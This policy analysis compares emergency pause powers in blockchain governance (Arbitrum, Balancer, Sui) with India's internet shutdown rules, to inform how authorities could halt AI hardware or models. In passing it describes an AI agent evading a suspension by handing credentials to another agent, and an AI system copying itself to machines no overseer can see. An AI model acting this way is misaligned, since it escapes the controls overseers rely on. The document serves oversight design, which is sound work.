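Arbitrum One is a network that processes transactions cheaply and records the results on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its ARB token govern it by voting, as a body called ArbitrumDAO. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* lets a 12-member Security Council act without delay in a security emergency if nine members sign. The council can install any software upgrade, a far broader power than pausing one contract. The constitution limits this power to a "true security emergency", but the council decides what counts as one.

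Routine upgrades by the council also need nine signatures, so the additional safeguard is a delay. An upgrade waits eight days on Arbitrum, then about a week for the message to reach Ethereum, then another three days. Arbitrum's *Non-emergency action to facilitate key rotation of Security Council* (2025) gives a total of about 18 days for replacing one member's signing key. The delays let users who object withdraw their money before the change takes effect. A software change that starts with the token holders typically takes at least 42 days.

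After an emergency action, the council must publish a full report on what it did and why. The report is due "at an appropriate time", with no fixed deadline. Token holders elect the members, six at a time, and can vote to reduce or abolish the emergency power. Four members can block any action by refusing to sign, so the constitution recommends that no more than three come from the same organisation.

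With the response times in the five-approver model, collecting nine signatures from a panel of 12 would take about 25 minutes on average, and 49% of justified halts would meet the 24-minute deadline. An abusive order would almost never succeed if the members were independent.

### Two emergency actions in 2026

On 18 April 2026, a thief took tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a service whose tokens represent deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency. Late on 20 April, Eastern time, Arbitrum's Security Council froze about $71 million of ether linked to the theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Identifying the thief may have taken up part of the two-day delay, since BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* says the council relied on information from law enforcement.

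The council's report, Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes how the council temporarily changed a contract on Ethereum so that it could send an instruction as if it were the thief. The council used this instruction to move the ether to a wallet the thief could not reach, and then restored the original contract. This did not affect anyone else's account. But Robby Greenfield pointed out in a reply to the report that the council had shown it could impersonate other users too. Several people who approved of the freeze asked the council to publish rules on when it may do this and who may request it.

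The ether stays frozen until the token holders vote to release it. Arbitrum's *26 May, 2026* (2026) lists a proposal to release it under a court order, with voting open until 28 May, more than five weeks after the freeze. Confirmation has the opposite default, since the halt ends unless a larger body approves it. Keeping the freeze in place until a vote suits stolen money, because delay does little to reduce its value. A company could go bankrupt if its chips stayed off for five weeks while others arranged a vote.

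The council acted again in May, after someone found a flaw that could have stopped the token holders' constitutional decisions from taking effect, including any decision to limit the council's powers. The council could have repaired the damage, but the token holders would have had to rely on the council to restore their ability to limit its powers.

According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the report on the May case, members received notice at 00:24 British time on 22 May. The transaction was ready to sign at 18:10 on 24 May, and nine members signed and executed it within 40 minutes, about 1% of the 66 hours the whole process took. The council could probably have moved much faster if necessary, but no money was at risk and any attack would have had to wait in a seven-day queue. Both emergency actions required engineers to write and check new code, whereas an order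 to use an existing pause function can be prepared in advance.

### The Balancer theft of November 2025

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts called pools. Some users deposit tokens in a pool, and others trade against those tokens. On 3 November 2025 an attacker exploited a rounding error in an older version, Balancer v2. As Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* explains, certain pools charged slightly too little for some trades. The shortfall was normally negligible, but the attacker reduced a pool's balance until the shortfall was large compared with what was left.

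The timeline below combines Certora's record with three other accounts. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* summarises Balancer's final post-mortem, Crypto Radar News (2025) gives the time the emergency controls triggered, and Rekt's *Balancer* describes the minutes and hours after that.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:45 | The attack begins |
| 07:46 | First detection |
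| 08:06 | Emergency controls trigger |
| 08:07 | Balancer's newer "v6" pools are on pause |
| About 09:15 | StakeWise, which issued some of the stolen tokens, takes most of them back |
| About 09:45 | The operators of Berachain, one of the affected networks, halt the whole network |
| 10:30 | Certora finds the rounding error |

The v6 pools stopped 21 minutes after the first detection. Crypto Radar News calls the response automated, but Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, say that Balancer's team triggered the pause after an alert from Hypernative, a monitoring company. The pause came more than two hours before Certora worked out what was wrong. If the key holders had waited for an explanation, the attacker would have had that time to empty the v6 pools.

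The pause blocked the attack and protected $19.3 million, and large depositors could still withdraw their money afterwards. AMBCrypto puts the whole exploit at $121.1 million, of which Balancer and others protected or recovered $45.7 million and the attackers kept $75.4 million.

Most of the losses came from the older "v5" pools, which nobody could pause. Balancer had let key holders pause each pool only during a fixed period, which had ended for the v5 pools. Balancer and Certora later rescued $4.1 million by emptying v5 pools that the attackers had not yet reached, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*. The blockchain records that the proposal uses to calculate refunds suggest that the rescue took place about nine days after the theft.

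StakeWise recovered about $21 million with a multisig of seven stakeholders. It destroyed stolen tokens in the attacker's wallet and issued replacements to an address that its voters controlled. Its team then started a vote to give up this power.

Elem and Talmon report that another network, Sonic, froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours but still lost 78.5% of the money. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker signed permissions that let a different address move the tokens. An order to suspend one AI agent's account could fail in the same way if the agent had already passed its credentials to another agent.

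### When the power to pause expires

After a single pause expires, the key holders can still pause the program in the next emergency. Once their power to pause expires, as it had for the v5 pools, users no longer have to trust them, but nobody can stop the program if an error comes to light.

Balancer put a time limit on the pause power because many users choose smart contracts so that no company can interfere with their money, and a permanent pause function undermines that promise. But the expiry date was unrelated to whether the code was safe. The error was still there, and the older pools still held tens of millions of dollars.

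Elem and Talmon recommend that a pausing power expire only after a project meets security milestones, such as a formal verification (a mathematical proof that the code has certain properties) or a long period in which paid bug-hunters find nothing serious. Certora had formally verified important properties of Balancer's v2 stable pools in 2022, and Balancer had also commissioned several audits and offered bug bounties. But the properties Certora proved did not rule out the rounding error, so a rule based on these milestones might have let the pausing power expire while the error remained.

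Their other recommendation, a mandate that ends unless voters periodically renew it, seems better. The Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for blockchain addresses, gives its ENS DAO Security Council a narrow mandate with a time limit. For two years, any four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal before it takes effect. Regular renewal votes let voters end the mandate of an abusive council, and holding each vote well before the end date lets them keep a power they still need.

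Chips could have either problem. If a law let an authority halt a chip model for only three years, an attacker could move to older chips, as happened in effect with the v5 pools. The embedded off-switch has the opposite problem, because its permanent keys give the authority power over a chip for as long as it works. The power to halt chips should therefore last as long as the hardware is dangerous, but the people who hold that power should have to renew their authority regularly.

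The theft affected Balancer long after the attack. *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Hardt, proposed gradually closing the exchange after efforts to return it to profit had failed.

### The Sui freeze of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, a thief took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the operators whose computers approve transactions, froze $162 million (73%) of it the same day. In *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Jakobson credits the validators' speed but also notes that the attacker was slow to exchange the stolen money.

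The validators refused to process transactions from two of the attacker's addresses but kept the network running for other users. Each validator's vote counts in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of the stake, so validators with about a third can block it by refusing. Similarly, a few signatories can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence.

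Critics said the freeze showed how centralised Sui was. Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test* argued that, without formal checks, the validators' decision depended on informal agreement and the influence of the Sui Foundation, which supports the network. A validator needed a stake worth about $114 million, so a strong suggestion from the foundation might have been hard to refuse. If so, the validators did not approve the freeze independently. Regulators could also demand a similar freeze in a less clear-cut case.

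In a formal vote on 29 May, validators holding 90.9% of the stake approved returning the money, and the foundation abstained to stay neutral. Four of six key holders, drawn from Cetus, the foundation and a security firm, then had to sign to distribute it. The vote and the signatures made the recovery more legitimate, but the validators had already frozen the money before the vote.

A vote also doesn't guarantee protection against abuse. In September 2026 somebody spent $20,200 on enough voting tokens to take control of programs holding $9.5 million on Neutron, a nearly abandoned blockchain (White, *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*). Validators paused the Cosmos Hub, a separate network connected to Neutron, for about 24 hours to stop the money from leaving. The attacker still got away with $1.8 million, and the pause cut off everyone else on the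 Cosmos Hub.

### How long pauses take

Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures on blockchains between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 601 involved a technical attack that an emergency stop could in principle have limited, but a stop was used in only 130. They could verify who acted, when, and with what result in 52 cases.

| Who could order the stop | Cases | Typical time from alert to stop | Average containment success |
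|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

"Containment success" appears to be the share of at-risk money that the stop saved, since the Sui case scores 73%. The high figure for votes does not show that slow decisions work better, because several of the votes settled what to do with money that others had already frozen, and five cases are too few for a reliable average. Councils may have done better than fixed key holders because the councils faced easier cases.

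The delays in the table probably understate how long pauses take in emergencies generally. They are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time before anyone noticed the attack. The 52 cases also exclude every project that never managed to pause. *SoK* (2022), an earlier survey of attacks on financial smart contracts, found a much worse record. Of 183 victims, 87 had a pause function, but only 51 of those used it within 48 hours, and one within the first hour. Response may have improved since, but the two samples are too different to measure the change.

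These figures allow a rough check on the five-approver model. If a typical group of key holders needed three of five signatures and took a median of 30 minutes, the average response time per person would be about 43 minutes, rather than the 20 assumed earlier. The chance of getting three signatures within 24 minutes would then fall from 84% to 36%. The chance would be 71% for two signatures and 94% for one. These estimates are approximate because investigation took up some of the real delay and the groups had different thresholds. Still, they suggest that requiring three signatures slows the response more than the original model predicted.

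Some attacks are too fast for any panel to stop. A theft that uses a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction, can be over in seconds. Elem and Talmon say such thefts call for key holders or a council, but a pause that takes 30 minutes to impose can at best protect other pools. They also describe software that rejects any transaction that breaks rules written in advance. The developers of Linea, another network built on Ethereum, adopted this approach in January 2026.

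Narrow stops did at least as well as broad ones. Stops aimed at an account or a single feature had an average containment success of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those that stopped a whole application or network. They were also somewhat faster, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. This modestly supports trying to isolate a suspect AI system before shutting down a whole data centre.

### What carries over to chips

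The most useful lesson is to prepare the order before the emergency. Arbitrum's members waited almost three days for a transaction to sign, then signed it in 40 minutes. An authority with power over AI hardware could write and test orders in advance for a single machine, a site and every chip of a given model, so that approvers would only have to choose one and sign it.

Key holders would also have to be reachable. Arbitrum's *Security Council Members* tells members to spread across time zones, remain contactable in an emergency and take part in drills. Lewellen, writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, warns against having too many signers in one jurisdiction. A chip authority could go further and pay key holders to be on duty in shifts, since volunteers with other jobs may take an hour to get to their keys. Frequent drills would show how long signing takes in practice.

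An automatic trigger is safer for a short, narrow halt than for a long one. If Balancer's monitoring had raised a false alarm, traders would have been unable to use some pools for a few hours. An equivalent system for AI would throttle a suspicious job automatically, then ask the approvers whether to stop it.

The power to halt a system and the power to restart it can belong to different people. At Arbitrum, nine council members can freeze an account quickly, but its owner may wait weeks for a vote to unfreeze it. A chip authority would need a much faster way to lift a wrongful halt. Elem and Talmon's cost model counts the disruption from a pause only once, however long the pause lasts, but a hospital that depends on the halted chips could suffer far more on the second day than in the first hour.

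Shared keys can fail completely even when many holders must sign. An attacker stole about $12 million from Chainflip, a service for exchanging tokens between blockchains. According to White, in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*, the theft used a signature that should have required 100 of Chainflip's 150 validators. Chainflip replaced the key every three days and gave each validator only a share of it. The company says it has found how the key was exposed but has not published the details. A similar leak at a chip authority could let one attacker forge an order to halt every chip that accepted the key.

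Blockchains also have advantages that AI hardware lacks. Once a valid pause order reaches the blockchain, every computer that follows its rules applies it, and nobody can keep a pool running by disconnecting a machine from the network. Stolen tokens remain visible on a public record, so each signer can check the evidence without relying on logs that the suspect may have altered. An AI system can copy itself to machines that no signer can see, and much of the harm it does is harder to undo than a transfer of tokens.

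The other difference is consent. Arbitrum's users can read the council's powers before they deposit money, and the waiting period gives them time to leave if they dislike a routine change. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips cannot replace them in 18 days, and every seller's chips may be subject to the same control.

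## India's internet shutdown rules: delegated orders, expiry and review

People in an Indian district, unlike users of the blockchain services, have no choice when an official orders telecom companies to cut off their internet. India's rules delegate the authority to issue these orders in an emergency, make the orders expire automatically and require a review after they are issued. Officials have ordered hundreds of shutdowns over the past decade. Each order halts a network service, such as mobile data in one district, but leaves phones and computers running.

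### Who can order a shutdown, and for how long

Until 2017, Indian magistrates cut off the internet under Section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a general power to deal with urgent threats to public order. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* gave the decision to the home secretary, the senior civil servant in charge of the home department, in the central government or a state. The government told Parliament that it had issued the rules to streamline the process, according to Business Standard.

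The Department of Telecommunications' *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024) replaced them on 22 November 2024. An order now goes through these steps:

1. The home secretary issues a written order with reasons, after considering whether any other reasonable measure would work.
2. If "unavoidable circumstances" prevent this, an officer whom the home secretary has authorised can issue the order. The officer must hold at least the rank of joint secretary to the central government.
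3. The lower officer's order ends after 24 hours unless the home secretary confirms it.
4. A police officer, at least a superintendent, sends the order to a contact whom each telecom company has named in advance.
5. A review committee of three senior officials receives a copy within 24 hours and meets within five days of the order. It can set the order aside.
6. Any order ends after 15 days at most.

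The 24-hour confirmation rule has not changed since 2017, but several other safeguards are new or stricter.

| Safeguard | 2017 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Longest order | No limit until a 2020 amendment set 15 days | 15 days |
| Scope | No requirement to define it | Order must define the area and the type of service |
| Publication | Not required | Required, but with no deadline |
| Copy to the committee | By the next working day | Within 24 hours |
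| Committee meeting | Within five working days | Within five days |
| Committee's power | To record its findings | To record its findings and set the order aside |

An order needs confirmation only if a lower officer issued it. A home secretary can order a shutdown without anyone else's consent, and it can last the full 15 days unless the committee or a court stops it. By contrast, the two-stage rule modelled earlier required three approvers for any halt longer than a day.

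### What the Supreme Court required in 2020

On 5 August 2019 the Indian government cut off the internet in Jammu and Kashmir after ending the region's special constitutional status. *The Leaflet* called it the longest shutdown in India's history. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in court.

The Supreme Court of India (2020) gave its judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020) summarises the result: the government could impose a complete shutdown if it was not permanent and was both necessary and proportionate. The court set several conditions for using the power:

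- **Publication:** the government must make every order freely available, which helps the people affected to challenge it.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** officials may consider a complete shutdown only if it is "necessary" and "unavoidable", and must first look for a less intrusive remedy.
- **Real confirmation:** the lower officer must explain why the home secretary could not act. The home secretary must then assess the order independently, taking account of any change in circumstances.
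- **Periodic review:** the committee must meet again within seven working days of its last review and decide whether the shutdown is still lawful and proportionate.

The court also ruled out indefinite orders. It did not declare the Kashmir shutdown illegal, and it left the authorities to issue new orders that followed its guidelines. The judgment came 158 days after the shutdown began, when officials under a 15-day limit would have been on their eleventh order. In May 2020, the government still restricted the region to 2G mobile internet, so the petitioners in *Foundation of Media Professionals vs Union of India* (2020) were asking the Supreme Court of India for the much faster 4G.

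In the Bhasin case, the government gave the court eight orders, four from regional police chiefs and four from the Jammu and Kashmir home department confirming them. The government did not produce all its orders, so these eight cannot show how often the home department refused to confirm one.

### How often officials use the power

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, counted 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, across 12 states and territories. Officials imposed them during protests, conflict, communal violence and religious holidays. The total was India's lowest since 2017 but still about a fifth of the 313 shutdowns recorded worldwide. Only Myanmar had more, with at least 95.

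The 2024 rules came into force just before this lower count, but they may not explain it, because officials in several states still cited the old rules in 2025. Weather, elections or fewer riots could also change the count from year to year without any change in how carefully officials use the power.

The number of shutdowns also does not measure how much harm they did, because a three-hour shutdown in one district can count the same as one that lasts for months. Rosson and Anthonio count each exam period as one shutdown, however many times the internet goes off, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 included 52 separate disruptions.

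The count comes from #KeepItOn, a coalition that campaigns against shutdowns. The count combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts. Rosson and Anthonio acknowledge that it may miss cases and that later evidence may change the totals. The Internet Society (2026) maintains a separate dataset and recently audited it using a scale that rates how well each shutdown is verified.

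Official records would settle some of these doubts. According to PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services*, an Indian parliamentary committee recommended in 2021 that the central government keep a public database of shutdowns, partly so that it could correct departures from the rules. The 2024 rules do not require one. In the Bhasin case, even the Supreme Court could not tell which orders were still in force because records were missing.

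### Orders that break the rules

*Assessing legality of internet shutdown orders in India under the Telecom Act*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, reviews orders from 2025 and early 2026. Many still cited the 2017 rules. The home secretary of Uttar Pradesh cited them on 2 October 2025, ten months after the new rules had replaced them.

Some orders came from lower-ranking officials. In February 2025 the police superintendent of Jamui, in Bihar, suspended internet services to stop rumours on social media and cited no law. Under the 2024 rules, a superintendent may deliver a shutdown order but ranks too low to issue one. In October the deputy commissioner of Baksa, in Assam, cut off internet access across the entire district. The rules delegate power only to senior officers so that someone can act quickly without every local official being able to order a shutdown. These cases suggest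 that the limit does not always work.

Orders in Assam also ran "until further orders", despite the 15-day limit and the court's ban on indefinite shutdowns. SFLC.in dates the order in Karbi Anglong and West Karbi Anglong to 23 December 2025, and officials restored mobile internet there only after reviewing the security situation. When an order has no end date, officials have no deadline by which they must justify continuing the shutdown.

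According to SFLC.in, most orders went only to government departments and telecom companies, and the public often learned of a shutdown when the internet stopped working. SFLC.in warned in its *Comments on the draft Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, 2024* that the draft set no deadline for publishing orders online. The final rules set none either, and SFLC.in notes the lack of meaningful penalties for failing to publish.

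The Internet Society likewise found that authorities frequently exceeded their powers by issuing blanket suspensions. Neither group reports what share of all orders broke each rule. Their examples show that violations occurred in several states, but campaigners would give less attention to an official who followed every rule.

PRS Legislative Research lists shutdowns in four states between 2021 and 2024 that officials ordered to prevent exam cheating or rumours about leaked papers. In September 2024, Jharkhand cut off mobile internet across the whole state for 11 hours over two days. The other three shutdowns lasted between 3 and 12 hours. PRS questions whether ensuring a fair exam counts as a public emergency. All four shutdowns ended before the five-day deadline for a review committee to meet. But officials know exam dates well in advance, so they could have sought approval from an outside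 body first.

### The case for speed and local discretion

In the Bhasin case, the government's lawyer pointed to Kashmir's violent history, secessionist activity and provocative statements by political leaders. According to India TV, the government said its preventive steps had worked so well that there had been no deaths and no shots fired.

Earlier Indian rulings on public-order powers also give local officials considerable discretion. The Supreme Court's judgment cites one that allows a magistrate to restrict everyone in an area because it is hard to separate troublemakers from other residents. Under the same ruling, courts should give due weight to the opinion of the district magistrate, who is responsible for keeping the peace there. If a false rumour is drawing crowds towards a riot, an official in that district may understand the danger hours before anyone in the state capital.

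Critics reply that officials cut off whole populations without trying anything narrower. The government told the Supreme Court that it could not block only social media in Kashmir, and the judges answered that it should at least have tried to find out whether it could. Access Now's *One region, half the world’s shutdowns* (2026) quotes Namrata Maheshwari, a lawyer there, as saying that governments use shutdowns as "a first response to dissent and crisis". SFLC.in points to the students, workers and businesses cut off despite having no part in the unrest. They may also be unable to pay for things, because UPI, India's phone payment system, needs the internet.

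The government's claim about lives saved is hard to test because it also restricted people's movement in Kashmir at the same time. Even if the restrictions together prevented deaths, that does not show that the internet shutdown did. The argument for local knowledge is more convincing, but it mainly justifies letting an official act in the first few hours. It does not justify having the same government review the decision days later, or withholding an order that officials have already written.

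Officials can also limit the damage from shutdowns while keeping the power to order them. Bihar's guidelines, which the parliamentary committee cited, treat a shutdown as a last resort, keep it as short as possible and exempt some government services, such as banking and railways.

### Why the review committees offer little protection

Each state's review committee consists of the chief secretary, the law secretary and another secretary who is not the home secretary. This review is more independent than the first appeal in H.R. 9917, where the official who signed the order reconsiders it. But all three members work for the government that ordered the shutdown. The parliamentary committee recommended adding retired judges and eminent citizens, but the 2024 rules did not add them.

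The committee may also have little to examine. The rules entitle it to a copy of the order but do not require officials to send the police reports or intelligence behind it, or evidence of how the shutdown is affecting people. They also give affected residents no right to be heard. SFLC.in found that many orders used stock phrases such as "serious apprehension of breach of public peace and tranquillity", which are not enough for a committee to judge whether a shutdown was necessary.

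The central committee also reviews orders to intercept communications. According to a 2014 official response cited by PRS, the government issued 7,500 to 9,000 of these a month. If the committee meets every two months, as the draft interception rules required, it would have at least 15,000 orders to review at each meeting, which would take at least 250 hours at one minute each. State committees may have far fewer cases, but their members are also among the busiest officials in the state.

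No published national figure shows how often review committees overturn shutdowns. The 2017 rules gave them no express power to do so. In 2024 the Supreme Court said committees must publish their findings on internet shutdowns, but the new rules do not require it.

Making the review committee more independent may shorten wrongful shutdowns more than making it meet sooner. In an illustrative case, a home secretary orders a wrongful 15-day shutdown, and the committee meets on day five with a 10% chance of ending it. The shutdown lasts 14 days on average. If the same committee met on day one, the average would fall only to 13.6 days. A more independent committee with a 50% chance of ending the shutdown on day five would reduce the average to 10 days.

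Another weakness is that the 2024 rules do not mention renewal, so officials can apparently issue one 15-day order after another. Each new order must state reasons, but the rules do not require new evidence, higher approval or a larger majority, and they do not limit the total length of a shutdown. In the Bhasin judgment, the Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling that repeated orders under Section 144 would be an abuse of power. The 2024 rules contain no similar restriction.

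The court required a review every seven working days as a temporary measure until legislators set a maximum length for shutdown orders. A government could now argue that the 15-day limit has replaced this requirement. The first 158 days of a shutdown like Kashmir's would then receive 11 reviews, one for each order, instead of about 16. More reviews would help only if the committee saw new evidence or had different members, because officials who had approved the first ten orders would otherwise probably approve the eleventh.

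Officials can also bypass the telecom rules by using another law. In December 2025 authorities in Jammu and Kashmir used a general public-order power to impose a two-month ban on unauthorised virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around internet restrictions. A shutdown order under the telecom rules can last only a quarter as long. Police reportedly penalised about 800 users. US officials could similarly use the export rules to bypass H.R. 9917.

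### What carries over to halts of AI compute

India's practice of naming contacts in advance is worth copying. Data-centre operators, cloud companies and AI developers could each keep someone on duty who can authenticate a halt order and carry it out. This would save time without giving the government any new power.

The 15-day limit would be more reliable if the switch enforced it. A control system could reject any halt order that lacked an end date, a list of the affected machines or a valid signature from an authorised official. It could also hold the order until it appeared in a public log, with sensitive evidence kept separately for reviewers. These checks would take seconds and would work for a model service or a data centre's control software, but a chip with a lapsing licence would still need new signatures before it could restart.

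The first renewal should require more than the original order. After a day, investigators could show a reviewer the alerts, the system's logs and any test results, and explain why a narrower halt would not work. At least some of those who approve the renewal should come from outside the government that ordered the halt. As in the two-stage rule, the limit should apply to the machines or model affected, even if officials word the next order differently.

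Unlike most AI halts, an internet shutdown can silence the people who would object to it, which is a political advantage for the official who orders it. In Kashmir, a shutdown obstructed the press for five months, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *India should restore internet in Kashmir as court orders shutdown review* (2020). Journalists in Srinagar were using the internet at a government-run media centre on the day of the Supreme Court's judgment. When the US government forced Anthropic's models offline, the company, its customers and foreign politicians could complain publicly, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

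Outside scrutiny may therefore work better for AI halts than it has for Indian shutdowns. But a government could still use a narrow halt against its critics. If it secretly suspended the accounts of one newspaper that relied on AI to search leaked documents, few other users would notice.
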